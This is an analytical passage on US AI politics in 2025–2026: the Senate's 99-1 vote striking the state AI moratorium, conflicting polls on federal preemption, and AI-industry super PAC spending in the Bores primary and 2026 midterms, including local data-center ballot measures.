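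The opponents of the moratorium who could win Republican support were mostly not AI safety advocates. One group was state officials, including attorneys general and the 17 Republican governors mentioned earlier. Whatever they thought about AI, they had state laws and powers to protect. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that the moratorium would have halted more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures.

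Child-safety groups organised early. On 21 May, the day before the House vote, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, announced that it and three other groups had led 77 organisations in a letter against the moratorium. One of the four was Encode, a youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The Institute for Family Studies made a similar case to conservatives, arguing that the moratorium would have blocked state bans on pornographic deepfakes and a Utah law that stops mental-health chatbots from advertising to their users. Parents can picture these harms, and people can want to prevent them without believing that humans will lose control of AI.

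Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and other populists gave the opposition credibility with Trump's voters. The most important Republican was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a critic of the industry whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

Blackburn first tried to compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, and on 29 June they produced a version that lasted five years. Common Sense Media objected the next day that they had not consulted it and that the new version would undo the states' progress on protecting children. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that by that evening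 Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after four in the morning on 1 July.

Senators disliked the moratorium less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. With Blackburn, Collins and Hawley against it, the Democrats needed one more Republican, and once the outcome was clear, senators had little to gain by voting for the losing side. Republican leaders also had a larger bill to pass. The moratorium had made some conservatives reluctant to vote for the whole package, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The Senate then passed the package 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium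 for Now*. At that margin, one more unhappy Republican could have defeated the president's main legislation over a side issue.

### What the polls contributed

A week after the House vote, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights, a firm with a Republican co-founder. It found that 59% opposed putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Some other questions were much more leading. For example, 81% agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

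The poll also found that 52% of voters were less likely to support the budget bill because of the moratorium, while 15% were more likely to. The 52% figure is the one most likely to have worried senators, but it is weak evidence of how the moratorium would affect votes. Any respondents who first heard of the moratorium from the pollster could hardly have been holding it against a politician, and many of the 52% presumably already disliked Trump's bill.

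The effect of the polls is hard to separate from that of the allies, but the timing helps. Public opinion cannot have changed much between 29 June, when Blackburn backed a five-year moratorium, and the following evening, when she was trying to remove it. But in that time she learned how the child-safety groups and her Democratic partners saw the compromise. The senators' explanations also concern the laws at stake. Cantwell said the Senate could not "run over good state consumer protection laws", and she named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

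The polls mainly gave organisers material for their campaigns. Common Sense Media quoted the Echelon results in June when it announced that more than 60,000 people had petitioned the Senate. On the other side, Moore (2025), the president of the technology trade group TechNet, argued that Congress should pause state laws, citing a poll in which 76% of voters wanted a single national AI policy.

Public opinion still made it safer for Republicans to oppose the moratorium. In the Institute for Family Studies' June poll of 763 voters, only 7% strongly supported it, and Trump's voters opposed it by more than 20 points. Republicans who broke with the White House on it, such as Blackburn and the governors, were therefore unlikely to anger many people at home. But public opposition was not enough on its own to stop the moratorium, since voters were just as opposed in May, when the House passed it.

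The vote is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that public support for AI regulation was too shallow to move politicians before 2026. Senators changed position under pressure, but most of the visible pressure came from governors, attorneys general and campaign groups. The reputation of AI safety advocates also had little chance to do harm, since the most prominent opponents had no connection with effective altruism.

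### Two majorities on preemption

Polls on preemption seem to contradict each other. Depending on the question, voters oppose blocking state AI laws by about three to one, or prefer a single national policy to 50 state ones by three to one.

| Poll | Date | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, by Echelon Insights | May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
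| TechNet, by Morning Consult | 3–4 June 2025 | One national policy on AI development, or 50 state policies | 71% to 29%; later in the survey, 76% to 24% |
| Institute for Family Studies, by YouGov | 18 June 2025 | Law blocking states from regulating AI for ten years | 55% opposed, 18% in support |
| Institute for Family Studies, by YouGov | November 2025 | Blocking states from regulating AI, in a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% in support |
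| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025 | One national policy | 75% in favour |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Whether the federal government or the states should lead | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Bar states, let them act until Congress does, or let them set their own rules | 16%, 50%, 20% |

TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) offered voters no "not sure" option on its main question, which helps to explain why 71% chose a national policy. Morning Consult then gave the same people a series of statements, nearly all unfavourable to state laws, such as that 50 changing sets of rules would hurt small companies. When it asked the question again, the share rose only five points, to 76%. The larger problem is that the 76% chose a national policy, while the moratorium proposed only to end state ones.

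The opponents' polls have weaknesses too. On 26 November 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults a plain question about the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. The five answers drew between 14% and 30% each. If they were the usual two degrees of support, two of opposition and "not sure", support was at least 31% (the sum of the two smallest shares, 14% and 17%) and opposition at most 50%, far from three to one. An Institute for Family Studies poll, also conducted by YouGov that month, found only 19% in support, but it asked voters rather than all adults and mentioned a military spending bill, so some respondents may have objected to the bill as much as to the ban.

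The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question comes closest to reconciling the two results because it offered a middle option, letting states act until Congress legislates. Half of respondents chose that option, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI, including 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as fairly add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that two-thirds would accept federal law taking over once Congress had written one. The middle option doesn't specify how strong the federal law must be, which is what Congress was arguing about by the end of 2026.

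Voters who want Washington to lead on AI may not trust the politicians there. According to Public Citizen, 53% of Echelon's respondents trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked about "the federal government" and found it far ahead of the states. The word "politicians" probably explains part of the difference.

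### Preemption after July 2025

Cruz said in September 2025 that his moratorium was "not at all dead", according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Leading the Future, the industry's network of pro-AI political committees, prepared for another attempt by setting up an offshoot, Build American AI, to spend millions of dollars on advertisements for federal instead of state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

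On 18 November Trump called on Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, or to "pass a separate Bill". Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the party was considering it. The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so Democratic leaders' positions mattered more than they had in the summer. On 1 December Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoided taking a position, saying that the issue had not reached the leadership. Demand Progress, which had organised more than 250 groups against the measure, then published its poll showing that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted the party's leaders to oppose preemption. Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

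Trump turned to powers that did not require a vote. His executive order of December 2025 set up the Justice Department task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules, including laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

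Broad opposition to preemption gave states less protection against lawsuits and White House pressure, which can stop a state rule without a vote in Congress. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it never passed the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both states might have reached the same result without federal pressure, since business groups had been complaining about Colorado's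 law for two years.

In Congress, supporters of preemption began to offer more in return. The White House framework of 20 March 2026 would still have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI. It would have let them keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and let local authorities decide where data centers go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Neil Chilson, a Republican technology lawyer who favoured the framework, said in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that it covered the sticking points that might stop an AI bill.

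Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further with their discussion draft of 4 June, which would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks and admit independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticized it, and the Democrats who chaired a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who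 signed a letter against the freeze.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing its preemption clause to override state laws weaker than the federal one but not stricter ones. Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the head of a technology trade group, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fiefia disagreed about preemption at a Washington event on 1 December, but none of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

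### Blocking and passing

These outcomes fit the idea that public support helped more to block unpopular federal action than to pass new rules. They also fit a simpler explanation, that most proposals fail whatever the public thinks of them.

If a federal bill has a 70% chance of getting through each of four steps (a committee, the House, the Senate and the president), its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Public support could double that by raising the chance at each step to about 83%, but opponents could halve it by cutting the chance at a single step to 35%. In California, the industry needed to persuade only the governor.

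A fairer test of whether public opposition can block a proposal would be an unpopular one that had a good chance of passing anyway. The moratorium comes close, because it was in a bill that the president's party was determined to pass and that needed only a simple majority. Its failure is better evidence than the failure of preemption in the defence bill, which could have stalled for lack of Democratic votes. Even so, public opposition to the moratorium seems to have mattered because organised allies took it up. The popular federal safety rules had few such allies. No governor stood to lose power if Congress failed to require testing of advanced AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the parts of Obernolte and Trahan's package that cleared a House committee in July 2026 had still not reached the floor by mid-September.

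The main counterexamples are the states, which did pass new rules. They enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a trade group's count cited by Broadband Breakfast, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the same group had asked him to veto it. California and New York also passed laws on the most powerful models, which SB 1047 would have regulated. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophic harm. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Public support may have helped both laws, but it can't explain why Newsom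 accepted one bill and rejected the other, since national demand for AI regulation was almost the same in 2024 and 2025. The bill had changed much more, and some of the companies it would regulate, including Anthropic, now supported it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, lost his congressional primary six months after Hochul signed it.

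## What the 2026 midterm elections showed

Bores lost his primary just as voters were starting to care more about AI. If politicians had ignored the majority who supported AI rules because few people would base their vote on it, then as concern rose, candidates close to the AI industry should have lost votes, and officials who feared losing votes too should have changed their positions before election day.

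The midterms are an imperfect test of this. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a year when CNN's exit poll put President Trump's approval at 38% (The Blaze, *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters*, 2026), so many candidates backed by AI money would have lost anyway. Voters who were angry about AI also had several reasons, and the lack of safety tests was only one.

### Two networks with AI money

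Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. Within the network, Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and the nonprofit Build American AI can run "issue ads" without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026).

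Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group, which also has an arm for each party. It wants developers of the most advanced AI to be more open about their work and opposes overriding state laws. Scripps News (2026) found that its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred its money from going towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition matters less than it seems to, because paying for a nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million himself.

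The fight was largely between two parts of the AI industry, each with a commercial interest in the outcome. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates.

### How to deter legislators

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake collects a very large sum, spends it against a few candidates who favor strict rules, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. None of this requires voters to change their minds about crypto. After the 2024 elections, in which Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted, in a remark aimed at other legislators, that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

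Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the Leading the Future network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

A rival network can weaken such a threat without changing anyone's mind about AI. In the earlier example, a candidate gained 0.75 points by backing a safety rule but lost 1.5 if a super PAC attacked her for it. If a friendly super PAC answers every attack and halves its effect, the loss falls to 0.75 points, so she does no worse by backing the rule than by opposing it, even if she is certain to be attacked.

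The threat of campaign spending also weakens when a target wins. In 2026 crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He was running to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The Democratic primary would in practice decide the seat. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him according to totals based on federal filings, or about $15 million according to Stan and NDTV Profit.

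Bores lost to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg had 11%, HR NEWS reports. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on Lasher's campaign. Outside groups therefore spent roughly as much for Bores as against him, and the party establishment backed Lasher.

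The result is weak evidence about whether voters would support a candidate for backing AI rules, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The two men together took about 74% of the vote, and a Manhattan Democrat who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have chosen either.

Leading the Future's advertisements may still have decided the race. To produce the 4.1-point gap, the attacks would have needed to move just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. That is a larger effect than campaign advertising usually has in general elections, but primary voters are easier to move. The calculation assumes that Public First's larger spending achieved nothing. Sledge reports that many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the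 issue of AI".

The victory reduced support for Leading the Future among its own donors, whatever effect the campaign had on the vote. OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. That month Sam Altman, who had no public part in the network, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meanwhile, the Guardrails Alliance was raising and spending money specifically to punish candidates the industry supported.

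### How much they spent

Published totals range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks, congressional primaries only, from federal filings |
| $79 million | Stan | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races |
| At least $117 million | NDTV Profit | $54 million by Leading the Future and more than $63 million by Public First, the latter on Public First's own figures |
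| $250 million | White | The crypto and AI industries together |

Federal filings record what super PACs spend for or against named candidates for Congress. By that measure, Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan. The total of about $37 million is $17 million less than NDTV Profit's figure. Part of the difference is spending on state races, which federal filings do not itemize in the same way, including more than $2 million the network spent supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida. Issue advertisements by its nonprofit could explain some of the rest.

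Public First's numbers are harder to reconcile, and outsiders can't use federal records to confirm the $63 million it claims. If Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the $50.7 million that went into primaries, Public First spent about $23.3 million. It had put another $1.1 million into the general election by 26 October, for a total of about $24 million, well under half of what it claims. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, and its nonprofit may have spent much of the remainder on advertising that doesn't name candidates in a way that requires a filing.

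Fundraising totals add to the confusion about how much Leading the Future spent. Scripps News puts donations to the network at $125 million, and Stan says that it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. The difference would put its spending at about $105 million, about twice the highest estimate. But the $125 million may include pledges, because it matches the network's own total for late 2025, when its main committee had reported raising only $50.3 million.

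By either measure, the AI groups were not the largest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Who won in November

A few days after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, as had 10 of the 17 that Public First backed, according to NDTV Profit's count. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

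The industry side's higher success rate, 85% against 59%, is weak evidence of its influence on the results, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future spent its general-election money mostly on safe seats. HR NEWS reports that only 31% of the $7.4 million it had spent by 26 October went to races that independent forecasters considered competitive. Most of the candidates it backed in those races lost. White calls the focus on safe seats a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill from future members and makes the group look powerful.

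The network's largest spending in a competitive race supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives a total of $4.8 million spent for Graham by two committees, one of which was closely linked to Leading the Future but not part of it, while NDTV Profit gives just over $4.1 million. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan, so her defeat can't be attributed to AI money.

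Winning candidates did not always adopt the network's views. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future advertised for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California stressed "preserving American innovation", which is closer to what the donors wanted.

Public First's results bear more directly on AI regulation because several of its candidates were known for their work on it. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, unseated the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans in a competitive district, and Wiener won in California. Two of the three people Public First helped who had written major state AI laws are therefore going to Congress. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, which evidently did not prevent his win, although in such a year it may not have caused it. The Republicans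 Public First supported did worse. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he lost in November in a district that his party had redrawn to favor itself.

### What voters told exit pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them "a major factor", 56% in all. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters in the same poll would oppose a new data center in their community. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

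The 56% figure covers two subjects, so it does not measure how many voters had AI rules in mind. News reports also differ on what voters were asked, with some mentioning AI and data centers and others only data centers.

Few voters chose AI when pollsters asked them for the single most important issue. In NBC's October poll, 3% chose AI data centers, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A New York Times/Siena poll that month found less than 1%. AI came last, with 1%, in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, according to its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, whose remarks are reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). CNN's exit poll apparently didn't offer AI as a choice, since the results listed by The Blaze add up to 100% without it: 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration,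 and 15% for health care, foreign policy and crime combined.

These results are compatible, since somebody can vote mainly on the cost of living and still count AI as a major factor. But neither kind of question shows how many people voted differently because of AI. A loyal Democrat who disliked data centers could call them crucial even though she voted as she always had. Similarly, CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby, and most of them voted Republican anyway.

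A small number of switchers could still have mattered. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and Brown won by 50% to 45.1%. If one in twenty of those voters switched from the Republican, Jon Husted, to Brown because of data centers, they would make up 2.75% of the electorate, more than the 2.45% needed to erase Brown's lead. The real share is unknown and could have been as low as one in a hundred.

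*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, is the best attempt to isolate the effect of data center opposition on the vote. The researchers polled 1,000 adults in August 2026 and found that 48% of those who opposed local data centers planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race, against 25% for the Republican. The link remained after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the causation could run the other way, because Trump was the best-known defender of data centers and people who had turned against him may then have turned against data centers.

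Reason also reports that Democrats who led with data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is further evidence against a large effect. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving less to argue about. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

### Data centers on the ballot

Local ballot measures give clearer evidence of public opinion than candidate races because voters decide on the issue separately from any candidate. The usual count is 41 measures in ten states, and opponents of data center development won 40 of them. Later counts are a little higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions and rejected one, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

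Ohio accounts for about half of the data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 measures there, while *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (WOWO, 2026) counts 18 communities. Wilmington's votes on four separate zoning changes would account for the difference. Margins were often wide, with 79% voting for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87% for restrictions in Perry. Other measures only tightened zoning or required approval for new projects. Communities that put data centers on the ballot had usually organized against them already, so the results don't represent the whole country.

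Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta project the previous November. This was an unusually clear case of political leverage, and local officials across Ohio have probably heard about it.

Some politicians had already changed position for fear of something similar. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only" and defeated him. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, made a similar turn and lost the Senate race. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia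 from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Opinion on data centers had changed quickly. In September 2025, a poll by the energy news site Heatmap found the public evenly divided (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). By August 2026, Heatmap found 75% opposed to data centers in their communities (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Support for AI regulation, already high, hardly moved over the same period. Officials changed their behavior because voters started to blame particular people for specific data centers.

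More local votes were due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment in 2027 that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts.

### Electricity, jobs, hacking and safety rules

Opponents of data centers seldom gave reasons related to the safety of advanced AI. When the August researchers asked why they were opposed, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and only this group might have had safety rules in mind. In Ohio, people told a local reporter about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

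Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent a wider fear of losing jobs and livelihoods to AI. He is probably partly right, since CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do harm are more likely to oppose a data center. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, heard a vaguer complaint from voters, that the world was moving faster and they had less and less control over it. Neither account includes figures, and the open-ended answers suggest that people cited jobs much less often than water and electricity as a reason for opposing construction.

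Concern about AI safety itself most likely reached voters, if it did, through the year's security incidents. NDTV Profit names AI-enabled hacks, along with data centers, as a cause of growing concern. The published exit-poll results don't separate the two, and the surveys that repeated their questions in the summer ended too early to record a reaction to OpenAI's July disclosure. Candidates also raised the larger dangers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology billionaires who "build bunkers" while warning that their own products could cause human extinction, a subject that only the advocates talked about in this way a few years earlier. But this line is weak evidence that the subject won him votes, and he had several other things to run on.

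My best guess would be that data centers moved more votes than job fears did, and that safety rules moved very few.

### How each side read the result

Carson of Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates the success of his own group, which lost its most expensive race and seven of its 17 candidates. His claim that Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you" is better supported. Shaunna Thomas of the Guardrails Alliance told Miller and colleagues that the results showed both a revolt against data centers and the political damage of siding with the technology industry. Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, published a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats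 gained edge* (2026). That advantage does not show that the issue won Democrats votes, and Climate Power had campaigned on it.

Leading the Future pointed to the winning candidates it had backed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that anyone serious about AI regulation needed a broad coalition because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Under that rule, the network, which has about $20 million left, needs only a minority of senators to block a bill. The industry had also learned that it had an image problem. Infrastructure for America, a data center group, responded to the ballot measures with a voluntary pledge to be transparent and to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

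The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, concluded that AI was "on many voters' minds" without being a defining issue. It cited several of NBC's state exit polls, in which AI ranked behind the cost of living and corruption, and a Gallup poll in which AI ranked tenth of 11 issues. Cato's reading fits the data better than Carson's, but it gives too little weight to how an issue can change what politicians do without being voters' top concern, as Abbott's reversal shows. Cato expects broad federal rules to meet resistance from a White House that favors light regulation, and it expects more activity in the states.

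Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, expects the industry's spending to pay off once the new Congress sits. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI money. The votes of people like McAdams and Panetta will show whether Ghosh or Jacquez is right. Both took the industry's money and will face constituents who want more safeguards.

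Buchanan's survey gives reason not to treat the 1% as conclusive. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians of both parties routinely attack those industries but are slow to regulate them.

### Effective altruism in the campaigns

There is little sign that effective altruism affected any race. Miller and colleagues, NDTV Profit and the Cato Institute all reviewed the elections without mentioning it, although the White House and the Defense Department had been attacking the movement since September. Opponents of Public First's candidates could have made the same attack, since Amodei's company was the group's main funder. A mailing or local advertisement may still have used the label, and checking the advertisements against Bores would provide the most useful evidence.

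Public First's poor results with Republicans are the only results that the label might have worsened. A Republican candidate in October 2026 had reason to worry about taking money from a group that Amodei's company funded. But Public First spent most of its money in primaries, before the September attacks, and many Republicans with no link to it also lost.

During the campaign, ties to the AI industry itself were the liability. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. Bores, who lost in June to opposition funded by the industry, said in November that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".
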